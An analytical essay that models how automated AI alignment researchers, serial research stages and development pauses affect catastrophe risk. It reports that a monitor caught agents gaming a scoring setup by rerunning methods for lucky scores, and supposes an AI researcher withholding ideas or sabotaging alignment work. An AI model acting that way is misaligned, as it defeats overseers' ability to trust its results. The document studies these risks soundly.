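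Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up the development of even better AI. In the other, safe access to better AI improves people's ability to handle the next generation. If the first loop accelerates while safety work still depends on slow and scarce humans, he thinks the result is probably a disaster, unless little safety work is needed or developers hold capabilities back.

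Carlsmith proposes aiming for what Jan Leike called an alignment MVP (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Carlsmith argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could reach superintelligence safely on their own, they could build an alignment MVP first and use it to do the rest of the work much faster. He also thinks this approach could succeed even where people working without it would fail. It could still fall short, for example if companies give the automated researchers too little time or compute.

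### What automated alignment researchers have done

Experiments in 2026 have begun to test how much AI can contribute to alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether AI models that already help build their successors can help alignment researchers as much. Agents described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that lowers a model's rate of safety failures through further training, with minimal human intervention.

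Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a broader test through Anthropic's Fellows Program and published it in August as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures that researchers can already measure with public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. It kept trying for up to 48 hours. The agents could see one another's results.

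Each method was scored on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. Scores were combined across three to five benchmarks, and a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. The evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions, and one additional benchmark was hidden from them entirely. The leading method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

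For comparison, 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, had published on one of the failures, and had up to eight hours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent.

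An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding training chips, while one person's eight hours would cost up to $1,200. But Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have done better with more time and resources.

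Among the agents' methods, 98 percent of those for sycophancy and 95 percent of those for power seeking used the same basic approach. Agents that share a model and a literature may therefore crowd into the same approaches, adding speed without adding many independent directions. Sharing results seemed to help. When the researchers removed the forum where agents posted their findings, the score on sycophancy fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent, though this compares only one run with the forum and one without. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their performance.

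The study's benchmarks are stand-ins for misbehavior in real use, and nobody tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The check on general abilities could detect only large losses. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten reported cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet all ten passed. A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

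In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's score to 65 percent in simulated conversations designed to elicit bad behavior, compared with 72 percent for the released version. This is closer to the case that matters, where today's AI works on its successor, but it still concerns failures that people know how to look for.

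### Research that is hard to check

Carlsmith thinks that how far these results extend depends on how people can evaluate the research. In some work, people only need to check whether a number improved, such as the efficiency of a training method. In what he calls normal science, they can test a hypothesis against data or check a proof. In conceptual research, experiments and formal methods don't help much, so people have to judge the work by thinking about it, as they do in philosophy or with forecasts of the distant future. He thinks humanity has a good record in normal science and a much weaker one in conceptual work.

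Much alignment research, including most tests of training methods, is empirical and resembles normal science. Other parts are conceptual, such as deciding whether good behavior in weak systems is a reason to expect it in superintelligent ones. The August study involved the easiest kind of alignment research, because its agents were trying to raise scores.

This difference underlies a serious objection to relying on AI researchers. If AI is best at tasks with clear feedback, it will speed up capability research more than alignment research. Companies can check capability gains against benchmarks and eventually revenue, and they can usually retry after a failure, whereas a mistake in aligning a superintelligence might be permanent. Chen and colleagues recognize a milder form of the problem. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some failures may appear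 only when AI works on a task for days. They think progress on such failures might continue, but more slowly than progress in capability.

Carlsmith replies that research is hard to evaluate in other fields too, so the same difficulty should slow the automation of capability research and other sciences. He expects companies to spend heavily to overcome it, because they want to automate many kinds of valuable work. He grants that this is limited comfort, since broad automation of science might come too late if AI progress is very rapid, and evaluation errors in other fields may do less harm than in alignment.

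Carlsmith's main reply is that empirical work can help with conceptual work. Large numbers of automated researchers could test ways of using AI to help people judge AI output, study how systems trained on checkable tasks behave on tasks that people cannot check, and develop methods of detecting deliberate deception. Success would make it easier to trust AI with conceptual work. He admits that nobody knows how far such methods can go. For example, helping an average online worker evaluate new research in string theory this way seems hard to him. An AI that wanted to undermine the effort could also withhold its best ideas or sabotage the results.

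Suppose that half of the needed work is checkable and half is conceptual, and that agents make the checkable half ten times as fast. If progress of one type can replace the other, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast. If the field needs both, overall progress is only 1.8 times as fast, and it can at most double however many agents are used. If Carlsmith is right that checkable work speeds up conceptual work, this limit rises over time, but nobody has estimated how quickly.

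Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that slow progress is not the only danger. AIs doing alignment research could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment of a system's safety, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. One reason is that nobody can safely put a very capable AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers have to measure something else, such as honesty, and judge what it implies about behavior when the stakes are high. Human judgment on such questions is systematically flawed, so Bowkis and colleagues expect the research to contain systematic errors that nobody detects. The same problem affects decisions about which research directions deserve resources.

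A modeler can represent such errors as a chance that the apparent safety knowledge gives no protection. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent without safety research, and automated research appears to add 2 to S. The probability falls to 17 percent if the knowledge is certain to be real, but only to 23 percent if there is a 10 percent chance that it gives no protection. Doubling the apparent S to 4 would lower the probability to 2.5 percent in the first case but only to about 10 percent in the second. With that 10 percent chance, further research of the same kind could never lower the probability below 7.5 percent, because more AI labor adds to S without reducing the chance that S is wrong. Reducing that chance takes better methods of checking the research, which is the hardest kind of work to automate.

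## Allowing for work that cannot be done in parallel

In the production function, a low λ reduces the benefit of adding researchers, but as long as λ is above zero, a large enough team could finish ten years of alignment research in an afternoon. This is implausible, so the model also needs serial time, a minimum duration that even unlimited staff and chips could not shorten.

Some work must be done in sequence because ideas depend on earlier ideas. Researchers can't test a method of giving an AI system a goal until someone has worked out what it means for such a system to have one, and hiring a second team to start the test early doesn't help. Experiments also take time because some computations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. Beyond some point, more chips allow more runs but don't shorten any of them.

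New researchers also take years to train. If training takes three years and dangerous AI is four years away, a field that doubles its intake today has extra trained researchers only in the last year. If dangerous AI is two years away, the new students contribute almost nothing. A modeler can represent this as a lag between hiring and the resulting increase in L, the number of researchers. The other two sources of serial time need a new formula.

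### Stages with a minimum length

Suppose the research consists of stages that have to happen in order. Each stage has a fixed duration m, which nobody can shorten by hiring, and an amount of parallel work W, measured in researcher-years. With N effective researchers, the total time is

T = Σᵢ (mᵢ + Wᵢ/N)

A program might have three successive stages, each with a two-year minimum plus 300 researcher-years of parallel work. With 300 researchers, each stage takes 2 + 1 = 3 years and the program takes 9. With 3,000 researchers, each stage takes 2.1 years and the program takes 6.3. With 30,000, the program takes 6.03 years, and no number of researchers could bring it below 6.

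N counts effective researchers, so crowding still matters. If λ is 0.5, a field that grows from 300 to 3,000 people does the parallel work only 3.16 times as fast, and the program takes about 6.9 years instead of the 6.3 it would take without crowding. The formula assumes that the parallel work in a stage can't overlap with the fixed part. If they can overlap, each stage takes the longer of m and W/N, and 300 researchers would be enough to finish in 6 years.

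Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, describes the same limit. If a fraction f of the work goes k times as fast, the whole job goes 1/(1 − f + f/k) times as fast, which can't exceed 1/(1 − f). With 300 researchers, parallel work takes a third of the nine years, so extra staff can speed up the program by a factor of at most 1.5. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the rule to science and calculates that making 40 percent of the work 90 times as fast speeds up the whole by only about 65 percent. Duraisamy calls this simplistic, since it assumes that the bottlenecks stay the same.

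Stages make progress lumpy. After six years, a field of 300 has finished two of the three stages, and so has a field of 3,000. If only finished stages lower the hazard, the larger field has gained nothing by then, but a delay of four months would let it finish the third stage. (A regulator's cap on risk can also impose a minimum learning time, but faster learning shortens that one.)

### Soares's argument

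Soares argued in 2022 that alignment needs a lot of both parallel and serial work. In his illustration, aligning AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Nine hundred of these divide into independent five-year projects, which 180 people could finish in five years. The remaining 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, the field can finish with a year to spare. Research that brought AGI two years closer would then make success impossible, even if it also completed all 900 researcher-years of parallel work.

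These numbers are invented, and Soares says his real picture is more complicated. He puts observing the behavior of current systems at the parallel end and theoretical work on minds and goals at the serial end, with much of today's alignment research somewhere in between.

His evidence for long serial stages comes from the history of mathematics and physics. He doubts that general relativity, or Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry, could have appeared without someone spending years rethinking the basic concepts. He also thinks that technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas, until a new generation learns enough to understand the problem while still young enough to approach it differently, and replaces them. He argues that if alignment needs three such rounds, the field could hardly complete them in five years, whatever its size. Each round would have 20 months,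 less than most people take to earn a doctorate.

This matters because Soares expects little time after the first, rudimentary AGI appears, perhaps a handful of years at best. His reasons are that several groups would probably make the key discoveries at about the same time, AI researchers tend to publish their main insights, computer security is poor, and enthusiasts would press ahead. Alignment might then attract far more talent and money than it has now, but that would add researcher-years without adding calendar years.

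Soares was responding to people who defend research that advances AI capability on the grounds that it advances alignment more, for example by two units for every unit of capability. He thinks serial work limits progress, and that these people are using up serial time to get parallel work done.

Whether such a trade helps depends on how much of the schedule is parallel work. Suppose a project completes 20 percent of the parallel work but shortens the time until dangerous AI by 10 percent, and the field was on course to finish exactly on time. With 300 researchers in the three-stage example, the project saves 0.6 years of work but loses 0.9 years of calendar time, so the field no longer finishes in time. With 100 researchers, parallel work takes 9 of the 15 years, and the project saves 1.8 years and loses 1.5. A two-for-one trade like this helps only if parallel work takes up more than half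 the schedule, and it gets worse as the field hires more people.

The calculation assumes that the project brings dangerous AI closer. But building AGI might also require some steps in sequence, and research that advanced only the parts that are easy to do in parallel might not change the date. This defense of the project is weak if companies can reach AGI mainly by scaling up current methods, because few of those sequential steps would then remain.

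### Shorter stages and late starts

Better tools can shorten a stage even after a field has as many researchers as it can use. In the three-stage example, cutting each stage's minimum length from 2 years to 1.5 would save a year and a half in total, more than half of what a tenfold increase in staff saves. Soares's examples also come from fields where work is unusually hard to divide. Engineering projects often go much faster with more people, as wartime programs showed. But engineers need to know roughly what they are building, and Soares's side argues that nobody knows this yet about alignment. If so, the comparison with engineering will apply only after a conceptual stage is over.

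The experiments with automated researchers support part of his division, because the agents made fast progress in parallel on failures that people could already measure. The experiments offer little evidence about how long conceptual work takes.

Another reply is that some work cannot start until capable models exist. Interpretability research offers an example. The features that a small network learns from handwritten digits are hard for people to interpret, while many of those in a larger network trained on photographs are easy. Someone who had spent ten years studying only the small network might have learned little about how to read the large one. A modeler can give each stage an earliest starting date a:

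finishᵢ = max(finishᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) + mᵢ + Wᵢ/N

Suppose the third stage needs a model that appears in year 8. The field of 300 finishes its second stage in year 6, waits two years, and finishes the program in year 11 instead of year 9. The field of 3,000 finishes the second stage in year 4.2 and the program in year 10.1, so in this case a tenfold increase in staff saves less than a year. Delay helps this stage only if it lengthens the period between the model's appearance and the arrival date, so a pause that postpones both by a year gives the third stage no extra time.

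This reply weakens the case for slowing AI now but strengthens the case for slowing it later. Soares objects that nobody will slow down then. His disagreement with people who want to wait for better models is therefore partly about politics and competition, which the formula can't settle.

### Epoch AI's ceiling on parallel research

Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organization Epoch AI, has included limits of this kind in a model of technological progress. Standard growth models allow diminishing returns to research but assume that enough researchers can make technology advance at any speed. Trammell's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) gives the example of a robot factory. Today's engineers could not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many joined the project, because they have to find, install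 and test improvements over several rounds.

Trammell proposes that the research effort a field can use is the smaller of two quantities: its raw inputs, such as researchers and chips, and its "parallelization technology", meaning its ability to divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. Applied to alignment, this gives

dS/dt = σ · [min(L, Q)]^λ

where Q is the largest number of researchers who can work usefully at the same time. If Q is 1,000, a field with 10,000 researchers makes no faster progress than a field with 1,000. Without the ceiling, and with λ at 0.5, it would go about three times as fast.

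Unlike Soares's fixed minimum, Q can rise. A good simulator would let the factory's engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates AI agents lets a project use more of them. If better tools raised Q by 30 percent a year in a field with plenty of researchers, alignment progress would speed up by 14 percent a year at λ = 0.5. A delay would then give researchers better tools as well as more months of work.

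Trammell, like Forethought, asks whether automated AI research would keep accelerating. In this model, that depends on how fast Q grows. If Q grows at least as fast as research inputs, the ceiling never matters. If Q grows more slowly than those inputs but faster than the technology itself, progress still explodes, but later. If Q grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. So past data showing that AI algorithms improved faster than research inputs grew would no longer be enough to predict an explosion. If the algorithms improved more slowly, there would be no explosion in this model either.

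Nobody has estimated the growth of Q. Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of inputs usually limited research more than the ceiling did, so historical data contain little information about the ceiling. He still thinks a technological explosion is probable, and expects the switch from human to AI researchers to raise the ceiling sharply, since copies of a model share knowledge and don't need years of training. But copies also share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

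### Researchers that think faster than people

AI systems can shorten serial work in a way that extra people cannot, because they can think faster. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes people. Kwa, a main author of the method, explains in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that this length is the amount of serial human labor the model can replace, and that models usually finish much sooner than people do.

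When research is hard to divide, running an AI researcher faster helps more than running more copies of it. At λ = 0.4, ten copies make progress 2.5 times as fast as one copy. One copy running at ten times the speed makes progress up to ten times as fast, because it can build on each result before starting the next step. If both options use the same amount of compute, a developer should prefer the single fast copy.

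But AI researchers that think faster shorten only the part of each stage spent thinking. Suppose that the two-year minimum in each stage consists of 12 months of thinking, 6 months of training runs, 2 months of observing systems in use and 4 months of human review. AI researchers that think ten times as fast would cut the minimum to 13.2 months, and the three stages would take at least 3.3 years instead of 6. Thinking a hundred times as fast would bring the total down only to about 3 years. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* identifies three things that determine AI's effect on a field: the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In this example, after the first tenfold gain in speed, reducing the total further depends almost entirely on shortening the other 12 months of each stage.

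Training runs are probably the easiest of the remaining parts to shorten. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, puts the training time of a leading model at about three months. Four experiments at that scale, each designed using the results of the last, would take a year. If researchers find an algorithm that needs half as much compute, they can train an equally capable model in half the time instead of training a stronger one. This works only if they can spread the computation over enough chips.

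Forethought calculated that retraining would slow the acceleration of AI progress after full automation of AI research, but would not stop it. In its median estimate, software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles without retraining. With retraining it has to double six times, because one doubling goes into shortening the training runs, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. This assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up. In a simpler model that starts with 100-day runs, retraining raises the time until software capability becomes infinite (the model has no upper limit) from about 5 months to 16. With 30-day runs, the time rises to about 10 months.

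Retraining time partly helps alignment, because researchers can study the current model while a company trains its next one. If companies shorten their training runs to get ahead of one another, researchers have less time to do this, and alignment research benefits from the shorter runs only if it relies on runs of that size.

Observing systems in the real world is harder to speed up. If a failure appears only after an AI has managed a project for six months, researchers need six months to see it, unless they can build a realistic simulation that runs faster. Forethought has also examined the claim that companies would need years or decades to collect examples of every human job to train AI on, and doubts that this would stop progress from accelerating. But its argument concerns data for making AI more capable, so it is less reassuring about rare failures in a system nobody has run before.

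Human review may be the hardest part to speed up. A company can hire more reviewers to check independent results, but extra reviewers don't speed up a chain of decisions that each depend on the last. Twenty such decisions at two weeks each take 40 weeks. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a scenario in which AI progress slows because people become the limiting factor. Companies could shorten the wait by letting AI systems make the decisions, at the risk of more undetected errors.

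### Telling a fixed minimum from a low λ

A fixed minimum and a low λ both limit how much time hiring saves, and a short history can fit either one. Suppose a field with 150 researchers was on course to finish in 12 years, then doubled to 300 researchers, and its projected time fell to 9 years. The three-stage formula fits both figures exactly. So does a model with no minimum and a λ of 0.415, because doubling the staff raises the rate of progress by a third. The next table shows what each model predicts for larger fields.

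| Researchers | Years, with a six-year minimum | Years, with λ = 0.415 and no minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12 | 12 |
| 300 | 9 | 9 |
| 600 | 7.5 | 6.75 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 3.5 |
| 30,000 | 6.03 | 1.3 |

At 600 researchers the two models' predictions differ by only 10 percent, far less than the uncertainty in any estimate of how long alignment will take. At 30,000, a plausible number if AI systems do the research, the model with a fixed minimum predicts six years and the one with only a low λ predicts about 16 months. The choice of model also changes how people should prepare for an earlier arrival date. To finish in seven years, the field would need 900 researchers with a fixed minimum and about 550 with only a low λ. To finish in six, it would need about 800 with only a low λ, but no number would be enough with a fixed minimum.

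One way to tell a constant λ from a fixed minimum is to estimate λ repeatedly as the field grows. With a fixed minimum, the estimates fall. In the example, they are 0.42 for the first doubling, 0.26 for the second and 0.15 for the third. But the estimates could also fall because the field hires weaker researchers as it grows, so the modeler needs to know who joined.

Trammell suggests a cleaner test in which researchers give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measure their progress over a fixed period. Every group starts from the same point, so the test separates crowding from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. To detect a minimum completion time, researchers could instead record how long each group takes to reach a set target and plot that time against 1/N, where N is the number of agents. With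 a fixed minimum and no crowding, the points form a straight line that reaches the minimum as 1/N approaches zero. With a low λ alone, they curve down toward zero.

The working paper behind Epoch AI's analysis suggests looking at past improvements to the same kind of task. If each improvement works without the others, different teams could have found them at the same time. If later improvements work only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in sequence.

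Either test would be easiest to run on research with short experiments and clear scores, the part of alignment that Soares already expects to divide well. For conceptual work, the best available evidence may be records of how long past projects took, how much of that time researchers spent waiting for someone else's result or idea, and whether adding people ever shortened a project. Without such records, a modeler should run the calculation both with and without a minimum, because the estimate of λ alone won't show which is right.

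## Calculating what a later arrival date buys

Once the modeler has decided how much of the research must happen in sequence, the risk estimate has all the inputs it needs. The modeler then moves the arrival date and calculates how much the risk changes.

The modeler runs the production function up to the original date, T, and records the stock of safety knowledge, S. The modeler then continues the run to the later date, T + D, using the staff, compute and models that researchers would have by then, and records S again. For each date, the modeler multiplies the hazard of the dangerous period by e^(−S) to get H, then calculates the probability P = 1 − e^(−H). For the later date, H also includes the hazard that people face during the D months of waiting. The value of the delay is the difference between the two probabilities.

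Suppose that dangerous AI is 48 months away, research adds 0.02 a month to S at today's staffing, λ is 0.5, and the number of researchers doubles every two years. By month 48, S is 1.39. Suppose also that without any safety research, the dangerous period would have a cumulative hazard of 2.77, giving a 94 percent probability of catastrophe. An S of 1.39 divides the hazard by four, to 0.69, which lowers the probability of catastrophe to 50 percent.

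A year later, S is 1.91 and the hazard falls to 0.41. Without counting any risk during the delay, the probability falls by 16 percentage points, to 34 percent. If companies keep running their existing models during that year, at a hazard of 0.005 a month, the total hazard is 0.47 and the probability is about 37.5 percent, a reduction of 12.5 points. If the hazard during the delay were above about 0.024 a month, the delay would raise the risk.

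The value of a delay depends as much on the growth of the field as on the danger of waiting. The larger staff adds 0.52 to S in the fifth year, while today's staff would add only 0.24, and a modeler who used the lower figure would get a fall of less than 5 points. If the research has serial stages, S rises only when a stage ends, so the same delay might add nothing or a whole stage.

### When another year of waiting pays

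The break-even point has a simple form if all the danger from AI comes at a single launch. Damon Binder worked it out in a 2021 model, which Bostrom cites as a minimal version of the timing problem. Let μ be the yearly rate at which other causes could end humanity, and let q(t) be the probability that a launch at time t goes well. Humanity gets a good outcome only if it survives until the launch and the launch then succeeds:

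W(t) = e^(−μt) · q(t)

Differentiating gives

dW/dt = e^(−μt) · [dq/dt − μ · q]

The factor e^(−μt) is always positive, so W increases with t as long as

(1/q) · dq/dt > μ

Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as safety, meaning the chance of a successful launch, improves at a proportional rate higher than the background hazard. That rate can be low even when research is productive. Suppose research reduces the remaining risk at a steady rate of 10 percent a year. When the risk is 50 percent, the chance of success grows by 10 percent a year. When the risk is 10 percent, it grows by 1.1 percent a year, and when the risk is 1 percent, by 0.1 percent.

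If risk falls at a constant proportional rate r, waiting stops paying when the risk reaches

p* = μ/(μ + r)

With μ at 0.1 percent a year and r at 10 percent, a field that starts at a risk of 50 percent reaches this level, about 1 percent, in 39 years. An actor that faces more danger while it waits will launch at a higher risk. A government that expected a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed would launch at a risk of 9 percent. A new safety method that lowered the risk from 12 to 8 percent could lead that government to launch, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

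The condition also implies a limit on how long it can be worth waiting, because W(t) can never exceed e^(−μt). If a launch today has an even chance of success and μ is 1 percent a year, launching today is better than waiting more than 69 years, however safe the launch becomes.

The rule compares only neighboring dates, so waiting can fail the test this year and still be the right choice if research is about to speed up, as it might when better models become available. The rule also assumes that the AI systems are harmless until launch.

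### Very fast and very slow progress

Bostrom's constant-rate model weighs the same two quantities for people now alive, whose main danger while they wait is ordinary death. The launch date that maximizes their expected remaining years of life comes when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If m₁ were zero, this would be Binder's formula with m₀ in place of μ. The death rate m₀ is 2.5 percent a year, 25 times the background hazard in the example above, so people who care only about their own survival accept much more risk. If safety research achieved nothing at all, launching at once would still beat never launching at any risk below 97 percent.

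The next table applies the formula to an initial risk of 50 percent.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk at which launch is best | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | None |
| 3% | 44% | 4.3 years |
| 8% | 22% | 9.6 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

These figures come from the simplest version of the model. Bostrom later adds discounting of the future, a better quality of life after launch and risk aversion, which change the thresholds somewhat.

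The table shows that an early launch is better when progress is very fast or very slow. With an initial risk of 50 percent, waiting is worthwhile only if progress exceeds about 2.3 percent a year. With an initial risk of 90 percent, the longest wait is about 26 years, at a rate of progress near 1.5 percent a year.

This result concerns how long to wait, not how much one year of waiting lowers the risk. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the first year of delay lowers it by 45 percentage points when research eliminates 90 percent of the risk each year, and by one point when research eliminates 2 percent. From the same starting risk, faster safety progress always means that the next year of delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by more.

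### One percentage point a year

McAleese's 2022 estimate is simpler. He set the starting risk at 50 percent, between Ord's 10 percent and the 90 percent or more that he thought likely with no alignment work. He described two ways to estimate the rate of progress: extrapolating from an estimate of how much risk research removes over a short period, or guessing how long the whole problem will take to solve.

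McAleese's first method gave one percentage point a year, which is equivalent to a problem that takes 50 years to solve. Both figures express the same judgment, so their agreement doesn't confirm either one, and he offered no data on past progress.

The one-percentage-point gain from alignment research is about 300 times the yearly risk that he attributed to natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage together. He wrote that if those were the only other threats, humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without much added risk. The risk from other new technologies is larger, at 8 percent over this century, but that is still only about 0.08 percent a year, a twelfth of the gain from alignment research.

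If his rate is ten times too high, a year of delay removes 0.1 points of risk. That is still far more than the yearly risk from dangers such as asteroids and nuclear war, but barely more than the risk from dangers such as engineered pathogens, so a slightly larger error could reverse his conclusion that delay lowers total risk. He also expected that if alignment research has diminishing returns, its yearly benefit would eventually drop below the yearly danger from other technologies, so he didn't recommend delays of hundreds of years.

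His numbers easily pass Binder's test. If the chance of a safe launch starts at 50 percent and rises by one percentage point a year, it grows by 2 percent relative to its current level in the first year and by about 1 percent in the last. Waiting is worthwhile until the problem is solved, unless the background hazard is above about 1 percent a year.

### Turning a policy judgment into a rate

Gan bases the rate of progress on a forecast by the AI Futures Project, whose members also spent most of a week drafting ways to slow US companies down. They suggest four: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research, a rule that companies may automate AI research only with models at least nine months old, and a cap on each company's risk, enforced by outside assessors.

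They assumed "for the sake of example" that 18 months of development at full speed would carry a 75 percent risk, which the cap would reduce to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. They said they were highly uncertain about both the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment. With three leading companies, a 40 percent risk allows each about 1 percent a month.

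The AI Futures Project estimated the US lead over China at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because much of China's progress depends on copying American models and algorithms. A delay by the United States alone could therefore last about a year, and Gan uses 12 months as the limit.

The AI Futures Project did not attribute the 40 percent to any particular length of delay. Reading it as the result of a 12-month pause at the start is Gan's own choice, and it requires a safety productivity σ that satisfies

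h₀ · (1 − e^(−12σ))/σ + e^(−12σ) · ln 4 = −ln 0.6

The right side, 0.511, is the cumulative hazard that corresponds to a 40 percent probability. On the left, h₀ is the monthly hazard of the weakest model, 0.00235. The first term is the hazard during the pause, which shrinks as researchers learn. The second is the full-speed hazard, ln 4 or 1.386, reduced by a year of extra knowledge.

Solving the equation gives a σ of 0.086 a month, which means each month of research removes 8.3 percent of later hazard. The same equation gives the effect of other pauses.

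| Length of pause | Hazard while waiting | Hazard afterward | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.386 | 75% |
| 6 months | 0.011 | 0.827 | 57% |
| 12 months | 0.018 | 0.493 | 40% |
| 24 months | 0.024 | 0.175 | 18% |
| 36 months | 0.026 | 0.062 | 8% |

The first year lowers the risk by 35 points, the second by 22 and the third by about 10. The first month alone lowers it by 3.

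This σ is probably too high, because the policy that the AI Futures Project had in mind would, besides buying time, reward companies for withdrawing a model caught misbehaving, for choosing safer but costlier designs, and for close monitoring. If those measures alone halved the hazard, the pause would have to account only for the remaining reduction, and σ would be just under 0.03 a month, about a third of Gan's value.

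The timing is also open to dispute. Gan gives a general formula for what an extra month is worth, assuming that development afterward continues exactly as it would have:

v = σ · A − w

Here A is the cumulative hazard still ahead and w is the monthly hazard during a pause. This is Binder's comparison with the danger of running current models in place of the background rate. At the start, v is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. It falls as the models become more dangerous and less hazard remains ahead. After month 15.9 of the 18 it is negative, so a pause that late would raise the risk. If the company moves its capability compute to safety research during the pause, v turns negative after month 16.7 instead.

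The AI Futures Project instead wants to slow down mainly near the end, partly because smarter AI systems would make the extra time more useful. Gan's baseline excludes that possibility by holding σ constant.

### The same delay in different forms

So far a later arrival date has meant a pause followed by the original schedule. Companies could slow down in other ways, and the risk depends on which they choose. In Gan's scenario, the pace of capability research increases with the square root of the compute it uses, total compute doubles every six months, and better models speed up the research. At full speed, half of all compute goes to capability research.

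Cutting that share in half doesn't double the time needed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates the completion date T, in months, for any constant research share x:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) · (2^(18/12) − 1)

At x = 0.25, the right side is 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or 3.59, and T is 22.1 months. A company that gives up half its research compute therefore finishes only 4.1 months later. With the square root, it starts at 71 percent of its former speed, and it has more compute for the later stages because it reaches them later. The delay would reach a full year only if the company cut the research share to 7.7 percent.

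A pause has a similar weakness. After a 12-month pause, the company has four times as much compute, so if it again spends half on capability research, it works twice as fast as it would have and finishes 5.2 months late instead of 12.

But the company can also use less compute for capability research. Since its compute has quadrupled, one eighth of the new total equals half of the old total. With that eighth, it can repeat its full-speed path exactly, reaching every level of capability 12 months later, and use the other seven eighths for something else.

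The next table applies Gan's equations to each case, with the safety share held at 5 percent throughout.

| What the company does | Months to completion | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Goes at full speed | 18 | 75% |
| Halves its research share, to 25% | 22.1 | 66% |
| Pauses for a year, then returns to 50% | 23.2 | 52% |
| Cuts its research share to 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Pauses for a year, then repeats the full-speed path at 12.5% | 30 | 40% |

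The completion date is a poor guide to how much a delay lowers risk. Halving the research share and pausing for a year postpone completion by about the same amount, but the pause lowers risk more than twice as much, because the company gains a year of safety knowledge before any hazardous model exists. The two 30-month plans also differ in how long the company runs dangerous models. A company with a small research share crosses the upper levels more slowly and runs those models for longer, while one that pauses and then follows its original path spends no extra time at those levels.

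One benefit of rushing after a pause in this scenario is that the company runs each dangerous model for less time. Gan therefore finds that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 points even if researchers learned nothing from it, provided that the company then returned to its usual research share. This holds only if the danger of advancing depends on how much capability is gained, not how fast. If a sudden leap were more dangerous than a gradual one, as people who warn of a compute overhang (unused chips that allow a burst of progress) believe, rushing could cancel this reduction in risk.

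The value of a delay also depends on what safety measures could achieve without one. In the paper on compute allocation, Gan finds that taking compute from customers and spending it early on safety can cut the risk from 75 to 51 percent with no delay, or from 25 to 14 percent if the risk at full speed is lower. In the 75 percent scenario, pausing for a year and repeating the path without extra safety compute leaves a 40 percent risk, which is 35 points lower than at full speed but only 11 points lower than with the early safety compute.

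### The shortest time that is enough

A government might cap the monthly hazard and ask how long companies need to meet the cap. Under Gan's cap of 0.0492 a month, the strongest model requires safety knowledge S of 4.05. If a company uses all its compute on safety, S grows by 0.236 a month under the rule y(s), which is 2.74 times the usual rate and halves the hazard every 2.9 months. Reaching 4.05 therefore takes at least 4.05/0.236, or 17.2 months. Rearranging the schedule can't shorten this, because the company has to produce the knowledge before it runs the strongest model.

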